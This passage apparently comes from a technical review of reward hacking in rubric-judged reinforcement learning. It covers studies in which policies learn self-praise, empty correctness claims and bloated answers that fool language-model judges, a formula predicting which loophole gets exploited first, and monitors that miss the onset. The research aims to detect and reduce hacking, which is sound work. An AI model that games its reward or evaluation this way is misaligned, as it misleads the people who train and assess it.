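where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen responses have moved from what the policy would normally write. The early gain depends on $\alpha$ and the later loss on $\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The gold score peaks at 1 when the smaller model picks the best of about 150 responses, and drops to 0.75 when it picks the best of about 22,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fits is $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also peaks and then falls.

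Larger reward models and more preference data both led to higher gold scores, which fits the weak-judge explanation. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy only had the same effect as ending the run early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

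Collecting more comparisons increases the achievable gain only slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule in which this gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that training allows. By this rule, going from 4,000 pairs, about the size of the screenwriters' collection, to the 43,827 pairs that Fein and colleagues took from Reddit raises the maximum gain by only about 14%. Letting the policy drift much further than the data supports adds nothing and risks lowering quality. The rule fitted their experiments closely, but the experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, and the prompts were general requests that included code and mathematics.

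Random error alone probably did not cause the gold score to fall. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A draft that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average, and a draft that scores 4 points above is expected to be 2 points better. Selecting for high scores improves quality by less than the scores suggest, but it does not make the drafts worse on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors in their experiments must have had some other form.

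### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a term for errors that aren't random. They write the judge's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality, $B$ the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ the noise. In these terms, reward hacking means that the average bias rises during training while the average quality stays flat or falls.

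Suppose a judge adds 0.3 to any story that ends with a reflection. Story A merits a score of 0.8 and has no reflection, so it scores 0.8. Story B merits only 0.6 but ends with a reflection, so it scores 0.9 and ranks first in its group. The bias favours reflections on every prompt, whereas random noise of the same size would favour A on some prompts and B on others, and its effects would largely cancel over a long run. Once every story in a group ends with a reflection, they all receive the same bonus and are again ranked by quality. The habit persists because a story without a reflection would now lose 0.3 relative to the others.

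Nobody can observe the three terms separately in an ordinary training run. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, an environment to which they add one known bias. One judge scores the response against a rubric. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, and responses that have it get an extra 0.5. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing or reassurance, praise for the response itself, and a rigid structure. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on an instruction-following dataset and a dataset of health questions, with a larger Qwen model as both judges.

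Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues date its onset to the step by which the reward has diverged from the score without the bonus and the feature has become common among the highest-scoring responses. The last column below shows the model's WritingBench score after training, compared with 4.5 before.

| Training data | Injected bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | WritingBench |
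|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 4.4 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Rigid structure | 301 | 0.86 | 4.0 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 3.9 |
| Health | None | – | – | 4.1 |
| Health | Reassuring tone | 68 | 1.02 | 4.0 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 4.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 3.3 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. It is the odds of finding the feature in successful answers divided by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones have the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

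On both datasets, onset came later when the ratio was lower. The likely reason is that GRPO rewards every token in a good answer equally, including any favoured word. Answers that praised themselves succeeded less often, so for more than 450 steps the reward for answering well worked against the bonus for self-praise. Six runs can't establish this, and Wang and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation. If it holds for fiction, the biases to worry about are those that favour features of competent drafts. For example, a closing reflection probably appears more often in a coherent story than in one that breaks off before the end, so training would exploit a bias towards it early.

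After onset, the habit seems to spread faster when the model can easily produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the rigid structure, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when simply asked for it, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

The WritingBench scores fell even without an injected bias, slightly after training on instructions and by 0.4 after training on health questions. The judge's natural biases could explain this, but so could training on clinical answers, which probably does little to improve essays or stories. Of the biases injected in the health runs, only self-praise lowered the score much further. The scores are weak evidence about stories in particular.

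Some tests did not show the damage. The model that had learned to praise itself on the instruction data fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of instruction-following, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same features the model had learned to produce.

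They also built an agent to find the onset from the training logs, without access to the separate scores. It compared responses from early and late in training, counted suspicious features and narrowed down the step at which they spread. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps in isolation raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The same should apply to fiction, where one locksmith story with a closing reflection looks normal, and an editor would notice the problem only after seeing that nearly every story now ends that way.

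### Which flaw the policy finds first

In two of the eight settings there was no hacking, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced the favoured feature there. A policy can't learn to repeat something it never writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction that researchers can make before training. For each pattern $f$ that a judge wrongly accepts, they calculate

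$$\text{exposure}_f = N \, \hat{p}_f \, \text{FPR}_f$$

where $\hat{p}_f$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts it, and $N$ is the number of responses per training step. The result is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern should earn in each step.

Suppose 5% of a policy's locksmith stories end with a reflection, and the judge overrates 40% of those. Another 0.5% end by revealing that the visit was a dream, and the judge overrates all of them. With 256 stories per step, the judge overrates on average about 5.1 stories with reflective endings and 1.3 with dream endings. The policy should learn to write reflective endings first, even though the judge is worse at recognizing the fault in dream endings.

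Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared the policy's answer with the known answer, and its verdict was the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of empty response that contain no mathematics but that some judges accept, such as bare assertions of correctness. On its own, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote these only 19 times in 174,760 responses, too rarely for training to amplify any of them. So before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the empty responses in varying proportions.

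In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit one of the patterns, and each time the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern that the policy wrote most often in only 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, choosing pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. Exposure predicted correctly each time. This is strong evidence for the formula under these conditions, but the researchers had planted every exploited pattern, so it is less clear how well exposure predicts habits that a policy develops by itself.

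The study found that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate on ordinary answers (98% versus 93%). Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three, because the fine-tuned version accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems. The newest and largest judge in the main runs accepted essentially one pattern, but on 85% of problems. A judge with only half a billion parameters, designed for checking answers, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Resistance to exploitation is apparently separate from accuracy, and it doesn't require a large model, at least when the judge has a known answer to compare with.

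Closing a single loophole didn't help much. In four extra runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule. When they blocked the pattern that had dominated the original run, the policy exploited another, starting only 10 or 20 steps later. A pattern with lower exposure could also take over after the first had spread, if the judge accepted it more often than the first.

All exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Most responses to a hard problem earn nothing, so an undeserved reward is far above its group's average, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. A fiction judge usually gives graded scores, which should weaken the effect, but the story prompts that the policy handles worst may still be worth monitoring.

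### A weak judge and a strong judge with the same rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations most directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with rubrics from Li, Zhao and colleagues' RubricHub collection. For each subject, they did two training runs that differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and GPT-OSS-120B, a more capable model, in the other.

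A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses with the same rubrics, but its verdicts never served as rewards. On responses from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% of the criteria in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check, then calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected. If the newly credited criteria are worth 10 points and all three reference judges reject criteria worth 4 points, the share is 40%. Counting only new credits shows what training is currently teaching the policy.

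Under the weak judge, the rate of incorrect new credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's scores kept climbing, while the panel's levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way, so a more capable policy doesn't solve the problem.

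Results on HealthBench, an outside test graded by another model, also support the weak-judge explanation, although each configuration ran only once. The policy trained under the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.316.

The panel makes mistakes too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, the members scored between 79 and 81 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored 80, no worse than the panel, and the weak one scored about 75. So some of the credits counted as the strong judge's mistakes may be the panel's mistakes instead.

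Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 incorrect credits into three types of failure:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. For a story, the criterion might be that the locksmith's trade shapes both what she notices and how she speaks, and the judge gives credit when it shapes only what she notices.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response never stated, because it could infer it or because the main claim was there without the required support.
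- In 29%, the judge accepted something related but not what the criterion required. A criterion might call for a change that the narrator brings about, and the judge accepts a storm.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. This suggests that stronger judges make the same kinds of errors less often.

The middle type doesn't fully apply to fiction. A medical answer should state any warning the patient needs, so a judge that gives credit for an unstated warning is making a mistake. But stories often work because the reader infers something left unstated. Story A never explains what the house meant to the locksmith, and a good judge has to infer it from the bill. Training judges to credit only what a text states would make them better at grading medical answers and probably worse at grading fiction.

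### A warning signal without a panel

Three frontier models are an expensive way to check every criterion throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. They give the policy both the prompt and the rubric and have it write ten responses. Then they measure how probable the same policy finds those responses with the rubric in view and with the prompt alone. The gap is the average difference per token:

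$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{prompt + rubric}}\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of a token. If it is −1.0 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. As the policy learns to write from the prompt alone the way it would write with the rubric in view, $\Delta$ rises towards zero.

In all four runs, this signal tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, it peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or fell. The training reward didn't show this change, because it peaked at or near the end of every run. An engineer who stopped training at the signal's peak would have lost almost nothing in panel score.

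The signal is useful only if responses written with the rubric in view are a good target. In medicine they were, since the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. But the signal only measures whether the policy is moving towards what the rubric describes. If a fiction rubric encourages formulaic stories, the signal would show progress as the policy learned to write them.

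### A better score for a worse answer

The second half of the study examines faults in the rubrics. For the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. When the reference models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

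The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a safety warning, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid. During training, the share of criteria for required content that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what belongs in a good answer is much easier than listing every way an answer can become bloated or misleading, so a longer answer usually collects more points. Longer answers also contained more false claims, mainly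 because they made more claims overall. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational.

Judge error can't fully explain this reversal, because the same three models made both comparisons. They confirmed that the trained policy met more of the rubric, but thought its answers were worse when they judged without it. Even a perfect judge would have had to apply the same rubric.

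However, the judges without the rubric were given instructions that named five dimensions, including conciseness, and said that a long answer with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate one. These instructions were in effect a second, general rubric that penalized what the first had left out. The result still shows that the training rubrics omitted qualities a sensible evaluator might want, but it is weaker evidence that the answers became worse overall. Doctors and patients didn't compare the answers, and some might have preferred the more complete ones.

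The effect was also weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the judges with and without a rubric disagreed in this way on 33% of the prompts with a clear verdict from both, compared with 70% on the main test set. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues point to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, in which penalties carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't be why judges without a rubric objected less. A simpler explanation may be that the answers to HealthBench questions grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of almost 3.

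The choice of training judge still made a large difference. Across the four runs, apparently with GPT-5.4 as the only evaluator, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one. Using the strong judge therefore reduced the decline by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. Some of the remaining decline may come from the strong judge's errors, but the reversal in medicine suggests that much of it comes from the rubrics.

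Adding penalties to a rubric may not fix the problem, because the judge may apply them badly, as Li, Zhao and colleagues suspect theirs did in medicine. A judge can confirm that a fact is present by finding one sentence, but it has to read the whole answer to confirm that a fault is absent. A more complete rubric may therefore be of no use without a stronger judge.

### Attacking the rubric before training

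Better models could also help by writing better rubrics. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model looks for gaps in a rubric before training begins by trying to write a bad response that satisfies every criterion. One judge checks whether the response gets full marks, and a second judge, which doesn't rely on the rubric, checks whether the defect is real and serious. If both checks succeed, another model revises the rubric until the bad response loses marks. A reviewer then checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a revision.

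One of their examples is an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks, and the repaired version also checks the continent. For the locksmith prompt, an attacker could write a story in which the house explodes for no reason in the last line. This would satisfy a rubric that requires a change, no explanation and no stock phrases. The repaired rubric might also require the change to follow from something the narrator does.

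Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and safety. Rubrics written in a single step identified the better response 70.1% of the time, and repaired ones 77.1%. Having a model describe possible defects without writing a bad response raised accuracy only to 71.7%. The number of criteria hardly grew, which suggests that most repairs made existing criteria more precise.

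They then trained three small models on 2,000 general requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. For the smallest model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test, rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 18.2% for single-step rubrics. For a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, the margin was much smaller (42.4% against 41.7%). Yang and colleagues count the gains as indirect evidence of less reward hacking because they remained after corrections for length and formatting. But they didn't measure how often the trained models received undeserved credit, and a language model judged the final answers too.

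For fiction, the weak point is the second judge. It is easy to check that Paris isn't in Asia, but to confirm that a story is bad even though it meets every criterion, the judge has to recognize literary quality without the rubric. If it can do that, its overall verdict might serve as the reward directly. The repaired rubric would still be useful because a judge that needs less compute can apply it during training. The attacks may also differ from what the policy will write. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest drawing them from the policy's own high-scoring drafts.

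### What carries over to fiction

The argument about bias should also apply to fiction, because it doesn't depend on the subject. Any consistent error that changes the relative scores of drafts for the same prompt pushes the policy in one direction, and fiction judges probably make such errors. Li, Jin and colleagues found that judges preferred model-written sections of papers to the published originals. Motwani and colleagues saw repetition and stray tokens in stories from a policy they had trained on a static rubric.

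A stronger judge may not help with fiction as much as it did in medicine, where it came closer to a standard that experts largely share and can often look up. In fiction, a stronger judge might misread the text less often, and stop crediting Story C with a change, but still favor tidy endings as much as the weak one does. Omissions are also probably a greater problem in fiction, because the features a rubric can list, such as dialogue, imagery and a turning point, are mostly things to add, while much of an editor's work is cutting.

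Researchers could estimate how vulnerable a fiction judge is to exploitation before any training. They would take a few hundred of the policy's drafts and count how many have a suspect feature, such as a closing reflection. Then they would write a second version of each of those drafts without the feature, and have both readers and the judge choose between the versions. For each feature, they would multiply how often it appears by how often the judge prefers it when readers don't. The policy would likely learn the feature with the highest product first. Readers would sometimes disagree, so each pair would need several of them.

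Settling the dispute would take training runs. *POLARIS* (2026) describes a suitable setup, in which a frontier model scores long stories against a detailed rubric at every GRPO step and cites evidence from the text. An experiment could train copies of one policy on the same story prompts under four conditions, pairing a weak or strong judge with either an ordinary rubric or one repaired after attacks exposed its flaws. Each condition would need several runs, because a single run can go wrong by chance. To measure judge error, reference judges would apply the training rubric to the resulting stories, and people would check a sample of the reference judges' verdicts. Readers who had never seen the rubric would choose between stories from the trained and untrained policies without knowing which was which.

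If readers preferred the trained stories whenever the judge was strong, whichever rubric it used, weak judges would be the main problem in fiction. If they preferred the trained stories only with the repaired rubric, the original rubric's omissions would matter more. If they preferred the untrained stories in all four cases, even where the reference judges confirmed that the trained ones met the repaired rubric, that would suggest that no list of criteria of this kind captures what readers value.

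## Changing the criteria during training

All four conditions in that experiment would keep the same rubric throughout training, which gives the policy time to find whatever the rubric misses. Some researchers instead change the criteria during training, hoping that a trick stops raising the reward before the policy learns to rely on it. Motwani and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this in fiction. Their method, Rubric Curriculum RL, starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps.

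### Adding one criterion at a time

The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. At each step, the policy writes eight stories for a prompt, and each story receives a pairwise reward on every active criterion.

Motwani and colleagues arranged 13 criteria from basic skills to finer points of craft. The first is whether the story does what the prompt requires. Plot, character, tension, showing instead of telling, emotional resonance, thematic subtlety and pacing follow, then atmosphere, dialogue, openings and endings, and narrative voice. Originality comes last, so that the policy doesn't learn novelty at the expense of coherence.

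Old criteria stay in the reward, but the newest one counts for half of it. With $k$ active criteria, the weights are

$$w_{\text{newest}} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad w_{\text{each older}} = \frac{1}{2(k-1)}$$

When the fifth criterion, "show, don't tell", enters at step 400, it has a weight of 1/2 and each of the four older ones has 1/8. Suppose Story A wins six of its seven comparisons on the new criterion but only two of seven on each of the others. Its reward is

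$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{6}{7} + 4 \cdot \frac{1}{8} \cdot \frac{2}{7} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

The story's reward is above the group's mean of 0.5, so the policy becomes more likely to write stories like it. With equal weights on all five criteria, the reward would be 0.4 and the update would make such stories less likely. The extra weight lets the policy learn a new skill from a story that is weak in other respects.

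The schedule weights the criteria very unequally: over the 1,300 steps, the first criterion receives about a fifth of the total weight and originality about 4%. Originality also enters at step 1,200, when the policy has almost stopped learning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, follows a cosine curve. If it falls to zero at the end of the run, as in most such schedules, it is below 2% of its peak by step 1,200. In practice, then, the full method is a curriculum over perhaps ten criteria, and the originality criterion probably contributes little to how original the stories are.

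Motwani and colleagues chose the interval of 100 steps by training models on one criterion at a time for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality rose until about step 100 and then fell. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models. For example, a policy rewarded only for coherent plots might keep making them more coherent long after this has stopped improving the stories.

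This supports moving on at some point, but less strongly at step 100. The turning point might come later in the curriculum than in the single-criterion runs, because the older criteria stay in the reward and protect the rest of the story. The average over a few criteria could also hide large differences between them. Motwani and colleagues suggest detecting each criterion's turning point automatically in future work.

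### Results on three writing benchmarks

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, with stories of up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The model had only 200 training prompts. It had written them itself, by reading short stories and devising prompts that might lead to them. Motwani and colleagues evaluated the trained model on three benchmarks:

- Creative Writing v3 has 32 prompts, with three responses to each. A judge scores every response against a rubric and also compares it with responses by other models. Motwani and colleagues used three judges (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2) and added direct comparisons with the untrained model.
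- FictionBench relies entirely on comparisons. Two models each write two stories for 20 prompts, and GPT-5.2 judges each of the 40 pairs seven times, which gives 280 verdicts.
- The Lech Mazur benchmark requires a story of 600 to 800 words with ten given elements, such as an object, a setting and a motivation. GPT-5.2 answers eight questions about the story's craft, which carry 60% of the weight, and ten about how well it uses the elements. The formula penalizes uneven work. A story with 9 on half of the weight and 4 on the other half scores 6.25, not 6.5.

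The table compares the curriculum with a static rubric that the judge applied as an absolute score. The win rates are against the untrained model.

| Measure | Static rubric, absolute scores | Rubric Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|
| FictionBench, wins | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Creative Writing v3, wins (GPT-5.2) | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| Creative Writing v3, wins (Claude) | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Creative Writing v3, wins (DeepSeek) | 53.9% | 65.4% |
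| Lech Mazur score (untrained: 77.0) | 80.3 | 80.9 |

The curriculum leads in every row, though only slightly in the last. The FictionBench result is the best supported, because Motwani and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds. The curriculum's win rate rose to about 75% by step 1,300, while the static rubric's levelled off between 55% and 65%.

Creative Writing v3 also produces Elo ratings, which make the gap between the models look larger than the win rates do. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the curriculum model is rated 1577, the static model 1210 and the untrained model 1000. On the usual Elo scale, a 577-point lead would mean winning about 96% of comparisons, but the curriculum model won 69.3% against the untrained model. The win rates are easier to interpret because the ratings also reflect margins of victory and comparisons with other models. On the rubric, Claude scored the curriculum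 model slightly below the untrained one (40.0 against 40.8), although it preferred the curriculum model's stories in most comparisons.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the curriculum model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. The gains are therefore unlikely to appear only when other language models are the judges.

The curriculum model's writing also stayed more varied. At the end of training, the model's entropy was 93% of its starting value, compared with 73% for the model trained with the static rubric. On a measure of repeated phrases, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 11.5, the static model 13.6 and the curriculum model 7.5. The static model sometimes inserted non-English tokens or strings of symbols into its stories. One story gives only symbols for how long a reporter has covered small-town oddities.

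Larger models gained more from training. The trained 0.6-billion-parameter (0.6B) model won 54.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model of the same size, while the 14B model won 75.2%. Llama-3.2-3B, from another family, won 76.4%. The trained 4B model also won 40.0% of its comparisons with the untrained 8B model, up from 12.1% before training. Motwani and colleagues take the trend as a sign that the method may work even better on the largest models, but 14 billion parameters is still small. They also tuned the learning rate for each of the larger sizes and gave the 14B model 12 rollouts instead of eight, so size may not explain all of the difference in gains.

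### What the curriculum adds to pairwise comparison

Unlike the static rubric, Rubric Curriculum RL compares stories in pairs and changes the criteria during training. The ablations separate the effects of these two differences.

| Reward | FictionBench, wins | Creative Writing v3, wins (GPT-5.2) | Lech Mazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, static | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Absolute, curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
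| Pairwise, static | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Pairwise, curriculum | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the pairwise rewards. On FictionBench, they raise the win rate by 12 points without the curriculum. Adding the curriculum lowers the win rate by 2 points with absolute scores and raises it by 4 with pairwise rewards. On the Lech Mazur benchmark, pairwise rewards without the curriculum scored higher than the full method.

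The 4-point advantage is also small for a test of this size and could easily be chance. It amounts to 207 wins out of 280, compared with 195, and the 280 verdicts aren't independent because they come from only 40 pairs of stories. The better evidence for the curriculum is that entropy fell to 83% of its starting value within 300 steps when Motwani and colleagues removed it. Lower entropy means less varied drafts, which give the judge less to compare, so the drop could matter a good deal in a longer run, but it doesn't measure the quality of the stories.

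The human study doesn't show whether changing the criteria helps, because the annotators never compared the curriculum with a static rubric. The 70.5% result is evidence that the whole method improves on an untrained model, but a static pairwise rubric might have done as well.

The order of the criteria doesn't seem to matter in the way the design suggests. Motwani and colleagues repeated the training with three random orders and got win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on FictionBench. If the policy needed to learn plot before voice, these should have been lower than the win rate for the planned order, but none was. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from changing the reward rather than from a particular order. On Creative Writing v3, however, the same three orders had win rates of 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, so either the order matters on that benchmark or the measurement is very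 noisy. The first random order also has exactly the same FictionBench and Lech Mazur results as the main run, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Giving the newest criterion half the weight made little difference either. The win rate on FictionBench was 72.1% without this weighting. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model cut the win rate to 50.5%, which removed nearly all of the gain. The gains apparently require the policy to move fairly far from the starting model, which is also when policies exploit judges.

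The curriculum helps more in medicine. Motwani and colleagues trained the same model on HealthBench with 13 general criteria and an interval of 50 steps. With absolute scores as rewards, performance improved by 8.3% under a static rubric and by 13.4% under the curriculum. On a subset whose criteria several physicians had validated, the improvements were 7.5% and 23.9%. Adding pairwise rewards raised the curriculum's figures only slightly, to 14.6% and 25.4%. They suggest that comparisons add little because medical criteria are easier to verify, so a judge can already give meaningful absolute scores. This doesn't explain why the curriculum helps less in fiction. A judge of fiction may mostly pick the story it prefers overall, whatever the criterion, so switching criteria changes little.

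### Why a new criterion may not remove an old habit

A new criterion stops a trick only if it lowers the score the judge gives that trick. Story B, for example, ends by explaining what the house meant to the locksmith. At step 500, "emotional resonance" gets half the weight, and a judge that favours explicit feeling might score this ending highly. At step 600, that weight moves to "thematic subtlety", which explicitly penalizes moralizing conclusions, so the policy has a strong incentive to drop the explanation. But 100 steps later the weight on subtlety falls to 1/14, and by the end of the run it is 1/24. At step 1,000, a new criterion for satisfying or thought-provoking endings might bring the explanation back.

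Some of the judge's biases do not depend on the criterion. If the frozen judge scores longer stories higher under every criterion, the policy earns the same bonus for length in all 13 phases and can exploit it as it would under a static rubric.

The curriculum can remove some habits and probably only delays others. The published runs can't show which is more common because they end at step 1,300, just as the list of criteria runs out and the reward would become another fixed target. The falling learning rate also makes the late part of the run harder to interpret. By step 1,000 it is about a seventh of its peak, and smaller updates would slow exploitation under any reward. Stability between steps 1,000 and 1,300 is therefore weak evidence of stability beyond them. The learning rate doesn't explain the difference between the curriculum and static runs, though, because the static runs used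 the same schedule and still levelled off early.

A curriculum can also change the task instead of the criteria. Motwani and colleagues cite work on reasoning in which training on easy problems before hard ones improved the results, and they propose, but have not yet tested, something similar for long open-ended tasks. At first, the policy would do only the opening stage and the judge would apply only that stage's criteria. Later stages would be added along with their criteria. For a long story, the stages might be an outline, then a first scene, then the whole text. The rewards would then show which stage went wrong, which a single reward at the end doesn't.

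### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, removing a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Suppose the locksmith rubric has six criteria and the dropout rate is 50%. At one step, the reward might count change, voice and dialogue, and the next time the prompt comes up it might count dialogue, pacing and imagery. All stories in a group are scored on the same three criteria so that their rewards are comparable. The judge still grades each story on all six criteria in a single call, so dropout adds no judge calls.

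The technique borrows its name and its logic from a standard way of training neural networks, in which randomly switching off units keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between a response's verdict on criterion $k$ and its group's average, and $w_k$ the criterion's weight. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the response's lead over its group has

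$$\text{mean} = (1-f) \sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f) \sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

Suppose two stories each lead their group by four points under the full rubric. The first story's lead comes entirely from one criterion, while the second gains one point on each of four. With $f = 1/2$, both have an average lead of two points. But the first story's lead is either four or zero, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's is usually between one and three, with a standard deviation of 1. The update towards the first story is noisier, so the policy should learn a trick that satisfies one criterion more slowly than it learns to improve in several ways.

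According to the same formula, dropout makes the reward for a trick less regular but doesn't reduce its average relative to other improvements. This suggests that the model would still learn the trick, only later, although Yang and colleagues treat the derivation as an intuition and don't claim that it explains their results.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from other test sets with their own rubrics. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model, at their highest point and on average late in training:

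| Dropout rate | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

In science, the score fell by 16.4 points after its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout kept its advantage when Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data. In medicine, dropout rates from 20% to 50% all did at least slightly better than no dropout, while 60% did worse, presumably because too little of the rubric remained.

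Peak quality is nearly the same with and without dropout, especially in medicine, so an engineer who could tell when to stop training would gain little from it. Dropout is mainly useful in runs where nobody can tell when quality has begun to fall, as is usual in fiction.

Most conditions had only one run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with the same 50% dropout. The late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so the first run shows a gain of 3 points and the second shows none. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the 7-point gain in science with the 8B model, but it could explain the 2-point gain in medicine.

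Yang and colleagues also group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a unit, because similar criteria rarely all drop out together by chance. If three criteria all reward an orderly structure and each is dropped half the time, all three are absent at only one step in eight, and at the other steps at least one still rewards the same template. In their main comparisons, grouping raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain again came from the 4B medical model, where ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair of runs. For fiction, grouping by wording may miss criteria that overlap. "Emotional resonance" and "a satisfying ending" share few words, but a sentimental last line could satisfy both.

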